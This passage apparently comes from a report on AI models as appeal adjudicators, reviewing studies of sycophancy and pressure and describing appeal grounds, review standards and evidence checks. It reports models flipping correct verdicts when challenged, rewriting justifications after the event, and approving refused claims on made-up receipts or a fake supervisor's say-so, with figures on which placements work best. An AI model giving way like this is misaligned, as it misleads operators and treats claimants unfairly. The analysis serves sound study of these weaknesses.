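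Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, provide the data needed to tell the two explanations apart. They asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to pick the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 questions. When they asked again in the same words, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked the models to reconsider, none changed. When they argued for the rejected answer by expressing doubt, citing outside experts or offering reasons, 49% of the verdicts flipped. Citing experts was the most effective approach, flipping 74%.

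For 86 of the questions there was a record of which answer people preferred, which serves here as the right answer. The judges had picked it 68% of the time. Out of every 100 verdicts, the challenges did this:

| First verdict | Number | Share that flipped | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 45% | 30.6 |
| Wrong | 32 | 54% | 17.3 |
| All | 100 | 48% | 47.9 |

The judges were somewhat more likely to flip a wrong verdict than a right one. But about twice as many verdicts were right as wrong to begin with, so 30.6 of the 47.9 flips per 100 verdicts, or 64%, replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Accuracy fell from 68% to 54.7%.

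The same sum works for any judge. If a share *p* of first verdicts is right, and challenges flip a share *r* of the right verdicts and *w* of the wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *w* − *p* × *r*.

This is positive only if *p* is less than *w* ÷ (*w* + *r*). With the figures above, a judge gains from being challenged only if it starts out right less than 54 ÷ 99, or about 55%, of the time. If it started out right 95% of the time, 94% of its flips would be from right to wrong.

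A model can lose accuracy when challenged even if it changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of almost three to one. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 percentage points, because 88% of its initial answers were right. To break even, it would have needed a ratio of more than seven to one.

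An accurate adjudicator therefore has to be very selective about which challenges it accepts. The experiments made this especially hard because the challenges contained no new evidence that anyone had checked, and right and wrong verdicts were challenged equally often. Real appeals should do better on both counts, since people with a real grievance are more likely to appeal and can bring evidence that can be checked. How much better depends on whether the judge can recognise a sound appeal, which neither study of judges measured.

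### When the challenger agrees with the judge

The 49% comes from a test in which every challenge opposed the verdict. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the judge's original answer. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed in that test.

A drop was to be expected, since a judge has no obvious reason to abandon a verdict that the challenger agrees with. If only the opposing challenges had worked, and as often as before, about 24% of verdicts would have changed, all towards the answer the challenger favoured. But some changes went the other way. After the challenges, the judges chose the challenger's answer 49.4% of the time, slightly less than the 51.3% after a neutral request to reconsider.

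If the neutral request changed nothing, as in the first test, then changes towards the challenger's answer and changes away from it must add up to 19.4% of all verdicts, with about two percentage points more moving away. So roughly 9% of verdicts moved towards the challenger's answer and a little over 10% moved away from it. Judges dropped about one verdict in five whether the challenger opposed it or agreed with it.

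This looks more like a reflex than persuasion. The judges seem to have taken the challenge itself as a sign that they had made a mistake, and to have switched without much regard for what the challenger wanted. That is still a problem for an appeal system, because appellants always want a different decision, so a judge that switches when questioned will switch in their favour. The 49% rate does not seem to be fixed, though, since opposing challenges succeeded only about 18% of the time in the second test.

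The judges' stated confidence did not usefully predict when they would give way, since it was between 70 and 100 out of 100 in every case, including those where they changed their verdict. When they switched, they usually wrote a new justification that shared little with the old one, which the researchers interpreted as rationalising after the event rather than finding an error. Disagreement between the two models was again more informative than confidence, with 75% of verdicts flipping on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed.

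In one run the researchers applied the three kinds of challenge in sequence to 59 verdicts. The share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10.2% after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts, and 18.6% after the offer of reasons. Some appellants would have won if the conversation had stopped one message earlier. If an operator lets people argue with a judge in an open-ended chat, the outcome of some cases will depend on when the chat stops.

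### Newer models

Two benchmarks from September 2026 cover more recent models, but both tested them as assistants meant to help the user rather than as judges applying rules to the user's case.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who is sure of something false and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. A tested model failed if it eventually stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. This strict definition leaves out partial concessions, but it also counts as failures the few questions that a model got wrong from the start.

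| Model | False factual premise, 5 turns | False factual premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes if the test had lasted only five turns. The models held out better on stereotypes than on facts. The researchers suggest this is because developers train models specifically not to endorse stereotypes, but don't do comparable training to make them stand by correct facts. If so, resistance to pressure on one subject doesn't automatically carry over to another, and a good record on hate speech would be weak evidence of how a model would handle insurance claims.

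The model's position weakened most often under emotional appeals, in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility and 20.0% for faulty logic. This is only a correlation, because the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. The judges at Meta faced no emotional pressure, so their results may leave out one of the most common features of real appeals.

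Tang and colleagues also examined reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. In 50–89% of the failures they examined, depending on the model and the type of question, the trace still contained the correct position even though the model conceded the point in its reply. Giving those models more information would not have helped, because they had already worked out the correct answer. An operator who can read the traces could look for verdicts that contradict them.

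Gemini 3.1 Pro performed very differently in this benchmark and in *Jagged Judges*. As a judge it was one of the three steadiest models, but as an assistant it had failed on 93 of 100 false premises by the tenth turn. The comparison is imperfect because the questions, opponents and scoring all differed. Still, the results are a good reason not to predict how a model will behave as an adjudicator from how it behaves as a chatbot, in either direction.

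The second benchmark covers the newest models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and pressed for a favourable answer. On average, the models gave in in 33% of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, and individual models ranged from 14% to 46%. These scenarios are harder than ordinary conversation, partly because the researchers wrote two versions of each and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model is also one of the eight tested, so the selection may make its results look worse.

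Then they told the models to put accuracy first, and the 33% fell to 5%. GPT-6-Astra's overall rate of sycophantic failure, which includes things like undeserved praise, dropped from 27.4% to 3.1%. This is encouraging because adding an instruction takes far less work than retraining. But all eight models also became colder, more often ignoring or misrepresenting what the user had said about their feelings. That matters less in an adjudicator than in a chatbot, although people are more likely to accept a refusal that shows someone has read their letter.

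*FIGS* also comes closer than the judge studies to measuring both rates that an appeal process needs. One of its rules requires a model to change its position when the user supplies good new evidence, such as a verified message that proves the user's suspicion. At least 54 scenarios tested this rule, and no model broke it, with or without the instruction to be accurate. The instruction made the models much firmer without stopping them from accepting good evidence. This is encouraging, but the test may have been too easy, because it is easy for an assistant to agree with a user who turns out to be right. An adjudicator also has to check whether the message is genuine.

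### Where the tendency comes from

Two studies from autumn 2026 cast doubt on whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, and so on whether developers could fix it by changing that training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through their training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of instructions and good answers, and last goes through preference training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

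In the test most like an appeal, from Fanous and colleagues, a user disputes a correct answer. Models that had only been trained to predict text gave way in 59–78% of cases, more often than they did at the end of any later main training stage, so models can learn to give way without being rewarded for it. Perhaps they learned this from written conversations, in which people who have just been corrected often concede.

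These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the result may not carry over. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that human preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded more than 41,000 examples from three collections of preference data. They found that people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, for instance because the user had a fact right. However, when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in one collection and the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in another.

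The 10.6-point margin comes from the same collection that Sharma and colleagues analysed in 2023. So the two teams agree that people lean towards agreeable answers, but differ over how much this preference explains. Sharma and colleagues claimed only that human preferences were part of the cause, and that still holds.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from giving a model information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Many companies could easily attach a customer's history and preferences to an appeal, but leaving them out is safer unless the rules make them relevant.

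They also trained a small model with an AI grader whose marking criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than with criteria that played those values down. The effect is modest but relevant to a company that trains one model for both customer service and appeals.

### Human adjudicators give way too

None of this shows that people would do better. University teachers, for example, routinely receive requests to change grades. In *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, Li and Zafar (2023) found from the records of a large American public university that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to receive a favourable grade change. Surveys of students and teachers indicated that men also asked for regrades more often. In a controlled experiment, men were willing to pay more than women for the chance to ask, which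 left them better off only when the price was low.

This doesn't prove that the teachers gave in to pressure. They may have granted the same share of requests to men and women but received more from men, and some of the changes will have corrected real mistakes. But the result is still unfair if women with equally good grounds didn't ask. Even an adjudicator that accepted every sound appeal and rejected every unsound one would not remove that unfairness, because it can only decide the appeals it receives.

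Sympathy can also sway professional judges. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave American judges invented cases, keeping the legal question the same but varying how likeable one party was. In one case, judges had to decide whether a man had committed forgery by putting a false visa in his genuine passport. They were more likely to say yes if he worked for a drug cartel than if he was a father trying to pay for his daughter's medical treatment, although the definition of forgery did not depend on his motive.

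In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether precedent (earlier court decisions) supported the defendant. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy, while the human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent.

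GPT-4o looks restrained on that evidence, but it is also one of the two models that Dutta and Moharir talked out of about half of their verdicts. The timing of the pressure may explain the difference. In the war crimes case, the sympathetic facts were in the file before the model decided anything, and nobody argued with it afterwards. A developer who tests an adjudicator only on sympathetic case files could easily conclude that it resists pressure, even if it gives way when claimants dispute its verdicts.

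## Sorting appeals by the error they allege

In the experiments on AI judges, challengers could write whatever they liked, and the judge then kept or dropped its verdict. Courts and agencies usually expect an appellant to allege a particular kind of error, called a ground of appeal, and the reviewer changes the decision only after finding that error. Lawyers value grounds mainly because they save time and let disputes end. An AI adjudicator could also use them to shut out pressure. For example, the made-up consensus of reviewers that changed many verdicts in Meta's study would not count as a ground anywhere.

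A model could still invent an error to justify giving in. The judges that Dutta and Moharir tested usually wrote a new justification when they switched. The reviewer should therefore have to name the finding that was wrong and quote the passage in the file or the rules that contradicts it, and ordinary software should check that the passage exists. This check would catch an invented quotation, but it would not catch a bad argument based on a real quotation.

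### Five grounds and what each requires

New evidence is evidence that was not in the file when the adjudicator decided. The appellant has to supply it or say where the reviewer can get it. Before reversing the decision, the reviewer must find that the evidence is new and genuine, and that it satisfies a condition the claim had failed.

An appellant who alleges a misread fact relies only on evidence already in the file. Suppose the plumber's invoice in the laptop claim is dated 03/05, meaning 3 May, and the adjudicator reads it as 5 March, before the policy began. The policyholder points to the invoice and to the finding that conflicts with it. To allow the appeal, the reviewer must find that the adjudicator misread the date and that the correct date changes the outcome.

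An appellant who alleges a misapplied rule identifies the rule and explains why the facts already on file satisfy it. The reviewer must find that the adjudicator used the wrong rule, overlooked an exception or misunderstood a term.

A complaint about unfair procedure concerns how the decision was made. For example, the upload form may have lost an attachment, or the insurer may have relied on a fraud report that the policyholder never saw. The appellant has to show what went wrong and what they would otherwise have sent or argued. If the reviewer agrees, the usual remedy is a new decision rather than a payment, because a faulty procedure doesn't show who was right.

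The remaining appeals are plain disagreements, in which the appellant would have weighed things differently. Whether they can succeed depends on how much judgement the rules allow. A policy that requires proof of purchase allows very little, while one that requires "reasonable care" of the laptop allows more, as does a marking scheme for essays. When the rules allow more judgement, the appellant must explain why no reasonable decision-maker could have reached the result, and the reviewer must agree before changing it.

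### How wrong a decision has to be

A standard of review sets how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may change it. American appeal courts decide questions of law for themselves and give the first answer no weight. They overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, which *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948) defined as error that leaves the reviewing court with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. Where the law gives the judge a choice, such as whether to allow extra time, appeal courts overturn it only for abuse of discretion, for example when the choice falls outside the reasonable range or rests on a wrong view of the law.

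Appeal courts review questions of law most strictly because the law should mean the same for everyone. Two people with the same policy wording should get the same reading of it, and an appeal court can read the wording as well as a trial judge can. Appeal courts defer on facts partly because the trial judge watched the witnesses. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the clear-error standard even to findings based on documents. It reasoned that trial judges have experience in finding facts, and that repeating their work would take a great deal of effort and add little accuracy. Appeal courts defer on discretionary decisions because the law permits several answers, and a reviewer who prefers another of them hasn't found a mistake.

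Harmless error is a separate test, which a court applies once it has found a mistake. If the mistake made no difference to the outcome, the decision stands. An appeal court has to estimate what would have happened without the mistake, but the operator of an AI adjudicator can correct the error in the file, run the decision again and see whether the outcome changes. A single rerun would not be enough, because AI judges sometimes change a verdict even when nothing relevant has changed.

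### New evidence and people without lawyers

English courts take their rule on new evidence from *Ladd v Marshall* (1954). Mr Ladd had sued for £1,000 that he said he had paid Mr Marshall in a house sale that fell through. Marshall's wife testified that she remembered no such payment, and Ladd lost. After obtaining a divorce decree, she offered to testify that her husband had received the money. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the case for a witness who admitted having lied. Its three conditions for new evidence, set out in Suesspicious Minds' *Fresh evidence on appeal* (2024), a post on a legal blog, are:

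1. The appellant could not have obtained the evidence for the trial with reasonable diligence.
2. The evidence would probably have had an important influence on the result, though it need not be decisive.
3. The evidence is apparently credible, though it need not be beyond dispute.

Meeting the conditions gets the evidence considered but does not by itself win the case. *Cache in the attic*, from the barristers' chambers 3PB, describes a recent example. A county court had found that a declaration of trust was a forgery. The man relying on the declaration then received screenshots of emails in which his opponent appeared to acknowledge a 1% share. She replied that the emails were forged too. In February 2026 the appeal judge admitted them and ordered a retrial on whether the declaration was a forgery. An AI adjudicator could likewise let new evidence reopen the finding it concerns without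 presuming the answer.

The diligence condition hurts people without lawyers, who often learn which document mattered from the judgment against them. By then, a court may hold that they should have found it earlier. In one case, Khan argued that the leading authorities do not deal with people who represent themselves. The Court of Appeal replied that it was "very much alive to the problems" such people have, but it had already endorsed the view that the *Ladd* conditions are the main factors. The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach to procedural rules in *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), holding that courts may make allowances for people without lawyers in running a hearing but should not usually hold them to a lower standard of compliance.

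Judges have sometimes relaxed the condition. Tromans, in *The right to appeal on fresh evidence*, cites a 2001 case in which the Court of Appeal overturned a judgment because of a letter that the appellant found only after the trial but might have produced there with due diligence. Courts are also more flexible in cases about children, according to the Expert Witness Institute.

Requiring diligence makes sense when two private parties are in dispute, because the winner has begun to rely on the result and nobody should be able to hold evidence back for a second attempt. Neither concern weighs much against an insurance customer. The order number in the laptop claim was probably in the policyholder's inbox all along, so a strict reading of *Ladd* would reject the best of the five appeals. A fairer test would be whether the adjudicator told the policyholder what was missing, and allowed time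 to send it, before refusing the claim.

### Separate routes for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decides whether veterans get compensation for injuries and illnesses linked to their service. Until 2019, a veteran who disagreed with a decision could only appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Veterans could add evidence until the Board ruled, and new evidence often sent the case back to a regional office for more work. Appeals took five years on average, according to *Practical Implications of the AMA* (Roberts, 2025).

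The *Veterans Appeals Improvement and Modernization Act of 2017*, in force since February 2019, separates new evidence from alleged error. The figures below come from *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* by Hennings (2026), a former Board judge who now works for a law firm that represents veterans. They are for fiscal year 2025, except the number of Board decisions, which is for 2024.

| Route | Evidence allowed | Cases | Share granted |
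|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim | The old file plus new and relevant evidence, which the VA helps to collect | 685,669 | 48.2% |
| Higher-level review | The old file only, which a senior reviewer judges afresh | 283,975 | 24.2% |
| Appeal to the Board | The old file, with new evidence or a hearing if the veteran chooses | 71,262 | 37%, at least in part |

The test for new evidence is much easier to meet than the one in *Ladd*. Evidence is relevant if it "tends to prove or disprove a matter in issue", and the veteran does not have to explain why it is late. Veterans can use only one route at a time for the same issue, but they can try them one after another. Those who act within a year of each decision keep their original claim date, on which back pay depends.

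The U.S. Congress also requires a decision letter to summarise the evidence and the law, list the findings in the veteran's favour and, after a refusal, identify the conditions that the claim failed to meet. Later VA reviewers must accept the favourable findings unless clear and convincing evidence contradicts them. These rules would suit an AI adjudicator well, because a policyholder could challenge the finding about proof of purchase without reopening the finding of water damage, and the reviewing model would have a narrow question to answer.

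Speed is the system's clearest success. In 2025, the VA finished 97.8% of higher-level reviews and 69.7% of supplemental claims within its 125-day target. The Board remains slow. Roberts reports that in June 2024, cases awaiting a decision on the existing file alone had been pending for 621 days on average, although the Board was still working through appeals from the old system.

The success rates are harder to interpret. Many supplemental claims succeed on evidence that was missing the first time because, as Hennings explains, lawyers generally cannot join a case until after the first decision. The published rate for higher-level reviews leaves out some mistakes. When a reviewer finds that the VA failed to gather required evidence, the VA closes the review and opens a supplemental claim. This happened to 27,348 reviews in fiscal year 2021, or 22% of those completed, according to the VA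 Office of Inspector General's *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act Decision Reviews* (2023). The published success rate that year was 17.9%, so it can't have included all of them. These veterans waited 196 days on average for a final decision, but the VA's statistics recorded two decisions for each veteran, both well within the target.

An operator that splits appeals into routes could easily produce the same illusion, so it should time each case from the first complaint to the final answer, however many routes the case passes through.

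Fresh review also takes time that reviewers may not have. In a survey commissioned by their union, 93% of the Board's attorneys said new quotas left them no time for a completely fresh review, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. One attorney described colleagues sending cases back after finding the first mistake and leaving any others for somebody else. The union has an interest in the quotas, and the VA says its accuracy has risen, with about 83% of claims free of errors. The inspector general's office told NOTUS it finds more errors than the VA does.

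Between 2020 and 2022, a separate court that reviews the Board's decisions returned about 80% of those it examined because it found the reasoning inadequate. Hennings cites research showing that the Board often then reaches the same result with better-written reasons. A language model can produce better-written reasons in seconds, so sending an AI decision back for an improved explanation would achieve even less. A reviewer who sends one back should have to say which finding might change.

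### Exam marks that are different but not wrong

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, distinguishes disagreement from error. Under its *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal*, two trained examiners can mark the same answer differently without either making a mistake, and a review should not replace one such mark with the other.

Ofqual's *Guidance on considering marking errors on a review or appeal* (2016) sets the order in which a reviewer checks each question. The reviewer first corrects administrative errors, such as an unmarked answer. If the question has only right and wrong marks, they check whether the examiner gave the right one. If it calls for academic judgement, they change the mark only if the examiner exercised that judgement unreasonably. Great Marlow School's *Post Results Services and Appeals Policy* (2026) gives pupils the current wording of this test,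 which is that "no reasonable examiner could properly have awarded" the mark.

The old system was unfair to pupils who didn't appeal, although the new rule sounds harsh on those who do. Suppose 100 pupils are each one mark short of a grade, and a second careful examiner would give 40 of them at least one more mark. If reviews adopt the second opinion, each of the 40 whose school requests one goes up a grade, and the rest keep the lower grade for work of the same quality.

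Something similar happened before the rules changed in 2016. Ofqual's *Making a mark…* (2014) reported that most regrades near a boundary came from preferring a second examiner's judgement to the first examiner's. Pupils who moved up a grade gained between one and two marks on average, within the difference that exam boards already tolerated between examiners. Sally Collier, then head of Ofqual, said in *Fairness at the heart of proposed changes to marking reviews* that professional judgement "needs to be exercised, and not overwritten".

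The evidence on whether reviewers follow the rule is mixed. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reported that they could tell errors from differences of opinion in the first summer and left more than half of the challenged marks alone. But Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* reported that the regulator had complained that exam boards had not done enough to end the old practices. Under the rule, the 38.8% of reviewed marks that changed in summer 2025 should all have contained errors. Either examiners make a lot of errors in the papers that schools choose to challenge, or some reviewers still substitute their own opinion. The percentage doesn't show which, because crediting a missed correct answer and reading an essay more kindly can each add one mark.

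An AI reviewer could settle it for its own decisions by recording which of the three kinds of error it found each time. It would also need the range of reasonable marks for an essay, which has to come from people. An operator could have several trained examiners mark a sample of essays and measure how far their marks differ. Running the model ten times would show only how consistent it is, and a model can be consistently too harsh.

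### The laptop appeals, sorted

The scheme gives these results for the five laptop appeals. The argument about other kinds of proof appears twice because its outcome depends on the file.

| Appeal | Ground | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order number that the shop confirms | New evidence | It is new and proves the purchase | Pay |
| "I have a receipt", with nothing attached | New evidence, incomplete | A receipt would satisfy the failed condition | Ask for it |
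| The policy accepts other proof, and a checked registration is on file | Misapplied rule | The registration meets the policy's definition | Pay |
| The same argument, with no registration on file | Misapplied rule | The argument is right, but the file holds no proof of any kind | Refusal stands |
| An angry letter | None | It challenges no finding | Refusal stands |
| A request for a second look, sent five times | Plain disagreement | The condition leaves no room for judgement | Refusal stands |

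If the adjudicator did look only for a receipt, the fourth row is a case of harmless error. The policyholder has read the policy correctly and still loses, which will feel like a trick unless the reply concedes the point and lists the kinds of proof the insurer will accept.

The appeal in the last row would have gone differently at the VA, which must grant every timely request for a higher-level review. The veteran need not prove an error first, because finding one is the reviewer's job. This approach is better for people who can tell that something is wrong but can't say what. If the registration had been on file when the policyholder asked for a second look, a reviewer who waited for a stated ground would have missed it. An AI adjudicator can combine the two approaches by searching the file for every kind of error after any first appeal, and reversing only if it finds one it can name. Whether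 repeat appeals deserve the same search is a separate question.

### Wrong routes and complaints that fit no category

When appeals are split into separate routes, people can lose because their evidence arrived at the wrong time or by the wrong route. In *Cook v. McDonough*, a veteran sent evidence after the VA's decision but before filing the appeal to the Board. The appeals court held that the Board could not consider it, because the law admits only evidence that arrives with the appeal or in the 90 days after it. Roberts points out that such evidence goes unread, however relevant, unless the veteran sends it again through a proper channel, and that veterans without lawyers may not know to do this. The Board must tell veterans if it disregarded late evidence, but it need not identify the documents.

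An AI adjudicator can read an ordinary letter, split it into allegations and send each to the right test, so people don't have to choose. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, built such a system for appeals about public contracts in Poland. For each allegation, it recorded the rule, the supporting facts and whether the appellant had withdrawn it. It labelled an allegation "undecidable" if the file lacked a crucial fact, so that missing information did not count as a bad argument. A claim to have a receipt, without the receipt itself, belongs under that label.

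The Polish team tested how well the system extracted formal details, such as filing dates and fees, from 101 past cases, but not how accurately it split up allegations. The best model, GPT-4.1, extracted the details correctly about 98% of the time. Even a 2% error rate matters if a mislabelled appeal is dismissed unread. The adjudicator should therefore show people how it has understood their appeal and let them correct it, much as the American Arbitration Association's system does with its summaries. The label should determine only which test the adjudicator applies, so that a labelling error can't end an appeal.

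Some fair complaints fit no category, however well the system sorts. If a pupil writes six exam essays and each is marked at the strict end of what is reasonable, the pupil may lose six marks, and perhaps a grade, without any single mark being an error. A reviewer who checks one question at a time will find nothing to correct. The same happens if an AI grader is slightly too harsh on everyone who writes in a second language, because each mark looks defensible and the pattern appears only across thousands of essays. Other people will object to the rule rather than to how the adjudicator applied it. An operator needs an "other" category for these complaints, handled by a person with the power to look at the whole result, and needs to count them regularly. If many are similar, the list of grounds for appeal is missing one.

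### Whether an AI's first decision deserves deference

Most of the reasons for deferring to a trial judge disappear when a language model decides a case on documents. The model saw no witnesses, the reviewer has the same file, and a second reading takes few resources. The remaining reasons are experience and skill, and the Polish experiment is discouraging on both. Karp and colleagues had three models sit the written part of the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which consists of drafting a judgment. The official examiners gave 37 marks out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to a smaller Polish model. The pass mark was 50. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions, partly because they cited irrelevant or non-existent ones. Even the examiners had thought at first glance that the judgments looked sound.

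The researchers then gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis and asked it to mark the same three papers. It awarded 88, 90 and 85, including 28 out of 30 to each for legal provisions. This was one case, and newer models have since surpassed those tested, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would draft a judgment. But it shows how a reviewing model can approve a bad decision that is well written, even when it has the correct analysis. A model also instructed to defer would have even less reason to check carefully.

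Reviewers should therefore take a fresh look at an AI adjudicator's readings of facts and rules. Deference still makes sense for real judgement calls because, as in English exams, a second opinion for those who ask is unfair to those who don't. But this reason holds only if the first marks were reasonable. Before telling reviewers to defer, an operator should compare a sample of the model's marks with those of trained examiners. Otherwise, a model that marks everybody too harshly will do so with no effective appeal.

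## Checking new evidence before it counts

In the laptop claim, a statement that a receipt exists and an order number that the shop confirms are both evidence that the policyholder bought the laptop. They differ in provenance, meaning where the evidence came from and so whether it counts as verified. An adjudicator has to track the provenance of everything in an appeal, because a dishonest claimant can say that a receipt exists but can't make an honest shop confirm a sale that never happened.

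### How much a statement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new information should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how often honest claimants would produce the information, divided by how often dishonest ones would. Suppose there is a 20% chance before the appeal that the policyholder really bought the laptop. With invented but plausible behaviour for the two groups, the sums are:

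| New information | Honest claimants who produce it | Dishonest claimants who produce it | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a receipt" | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| The shop confirms the purchase | 75% | 1.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 93% |

The statement adds about two percentage points even when the person writing it is honest, because dishonest claimants write it nearly as often. If the insurer started paying people who wrote it, every dishonest claimant would soon write it too, and the ratio would fall to 1 or below.

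These calculations explain why an insurer would demand proof of purchase, but the adjudicator should not use them to replace the rule. A policyholder whose story seems 93% likely for some other reason, such as a long history of honest claims, still has not met the policy's condition.

### One made-up fact in different places

Language models often lose track of where information came from, even when the operator has labelled its source. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 5.5 received an insurance claim for a stand mixer and twelve plates, with no proof of ownership or value on file. The model refused the claim. The customer replied that a copy of the store receipt was attached, but nothing was attached, and the model approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt". When the researchers put the same message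 into a new copy of the claim, the model refused and pointed out that nobody had verified the receipt.

The full experiment used 130 requests that the written rules clearly required the reviewer to refuse. They covered retail and insurance claims, university administration and banking. Each failed only one rule, because the file lacked a single item, such as a receipt or an exam invigilator's report. The model received the rules, a fact sheet marked as verified, and a note marked as the customer's own words and "not a verified fact". Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the requests, and the researchers kept only those on which two other models independently reached the intended decision. Two people then checked a sample of 53 cases, including some that deserved approval, and agreed with the intended decision on all of them.

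In the first test, only the customer's note changed. There were six types:

- neutral remarks about filling in the form
- a made-up fact that would fill the gap
- an argument based on the verified facts
- an emotional appeal
- insults and a threat to have the reviewer replaced
- a message from a fake supervisor who claimed to have approved the request already

The researchers ran Claude Haiku 5.5, Seed-2.0-Mini, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each with reasoning on and off. They added GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger OpenAI model that always reasons, which made nine settings.

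Arguments, emotion and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points over the neutral note. Pressure had moved the judges in Meta's study far more, perhaps because those cases were borderline, whereas here a written rule and a fact sheet settled the answer. The made-up fact raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models did not reason. With reasoning, the increase fell to 4 points or less for DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku, but Seed's rose from 22.1 to 28.2. Seed also approved 42.1% of requests with reasoning when the fake supervisor vouched for them, compared with 3.6% without, so operators can't assume that reasoning makes a model safer.

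The second test used the same wording for the made-up fact but changed where the fact appeared. The table shows how often each model approved requests it had refused when they came with the neutral note. For the last column, the researchers repeated the test with the fact in the reply to a refusal, after telling the model to treat everything the customer writes as unverified.

| Model | Reasoning | Only note in a new request | Second note in the request | Separate message after "Noted." | Reply to a refusal | Reply to a refusal, with instruction |
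|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 39.2% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 19.6% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 8.6% | 18.5% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 3.0% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 36.2% | 43.6% | 43.1% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
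| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 46.7% | 51.4% | 94.4% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

In every setting except GPT-6.1-Sol's, the same words succeeded more often as a reply to a refusal than in a new request, by 14 to 49 points. Every appeal follows a decision, so the appellant's claims arrive in the more persuasive position. Polite requests to reconsider and emotional pleas, also sent after a refusal, succeeded at most 1.9% of the time.

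The researchers also tested the made-up fact when the model had not yet made any decision. They either sent it in a separate message, after a scripted reply that said only "Noted.", or put it in the original request as a second note. The made-up fact succeeded more often in the separate message in six of seven settings, by 5 to 43 points, so the refusal itself was not the cause. When they repeated this comparison, the gap reappeared clearly in four settings. For Haiku it was smaller and could have been chance.

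No single mechanism explains the gap in all the models. The separate message and the second note originally had slightly different labels. When the researchers gave them the same label, the gap remained clear for DeepSeek and Luna without reasoning and for Seed with reasoning. For DeepSeek, the gap appeared only when the reviewer had replied between the customer's two messages. For Seed, simply splitting the customer's text into two messages produced most of the gap.

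GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests in any test. This is encouraging for operators who can afford a stronger model, but the result comes from one model that the researchers ran only once per case. It was also one of the two models that had selected the cases, so it faced only requests it had already judged should clearly be refused. For replies to a refusal, the result is compatible with a true approval rate of up to 2.7%.

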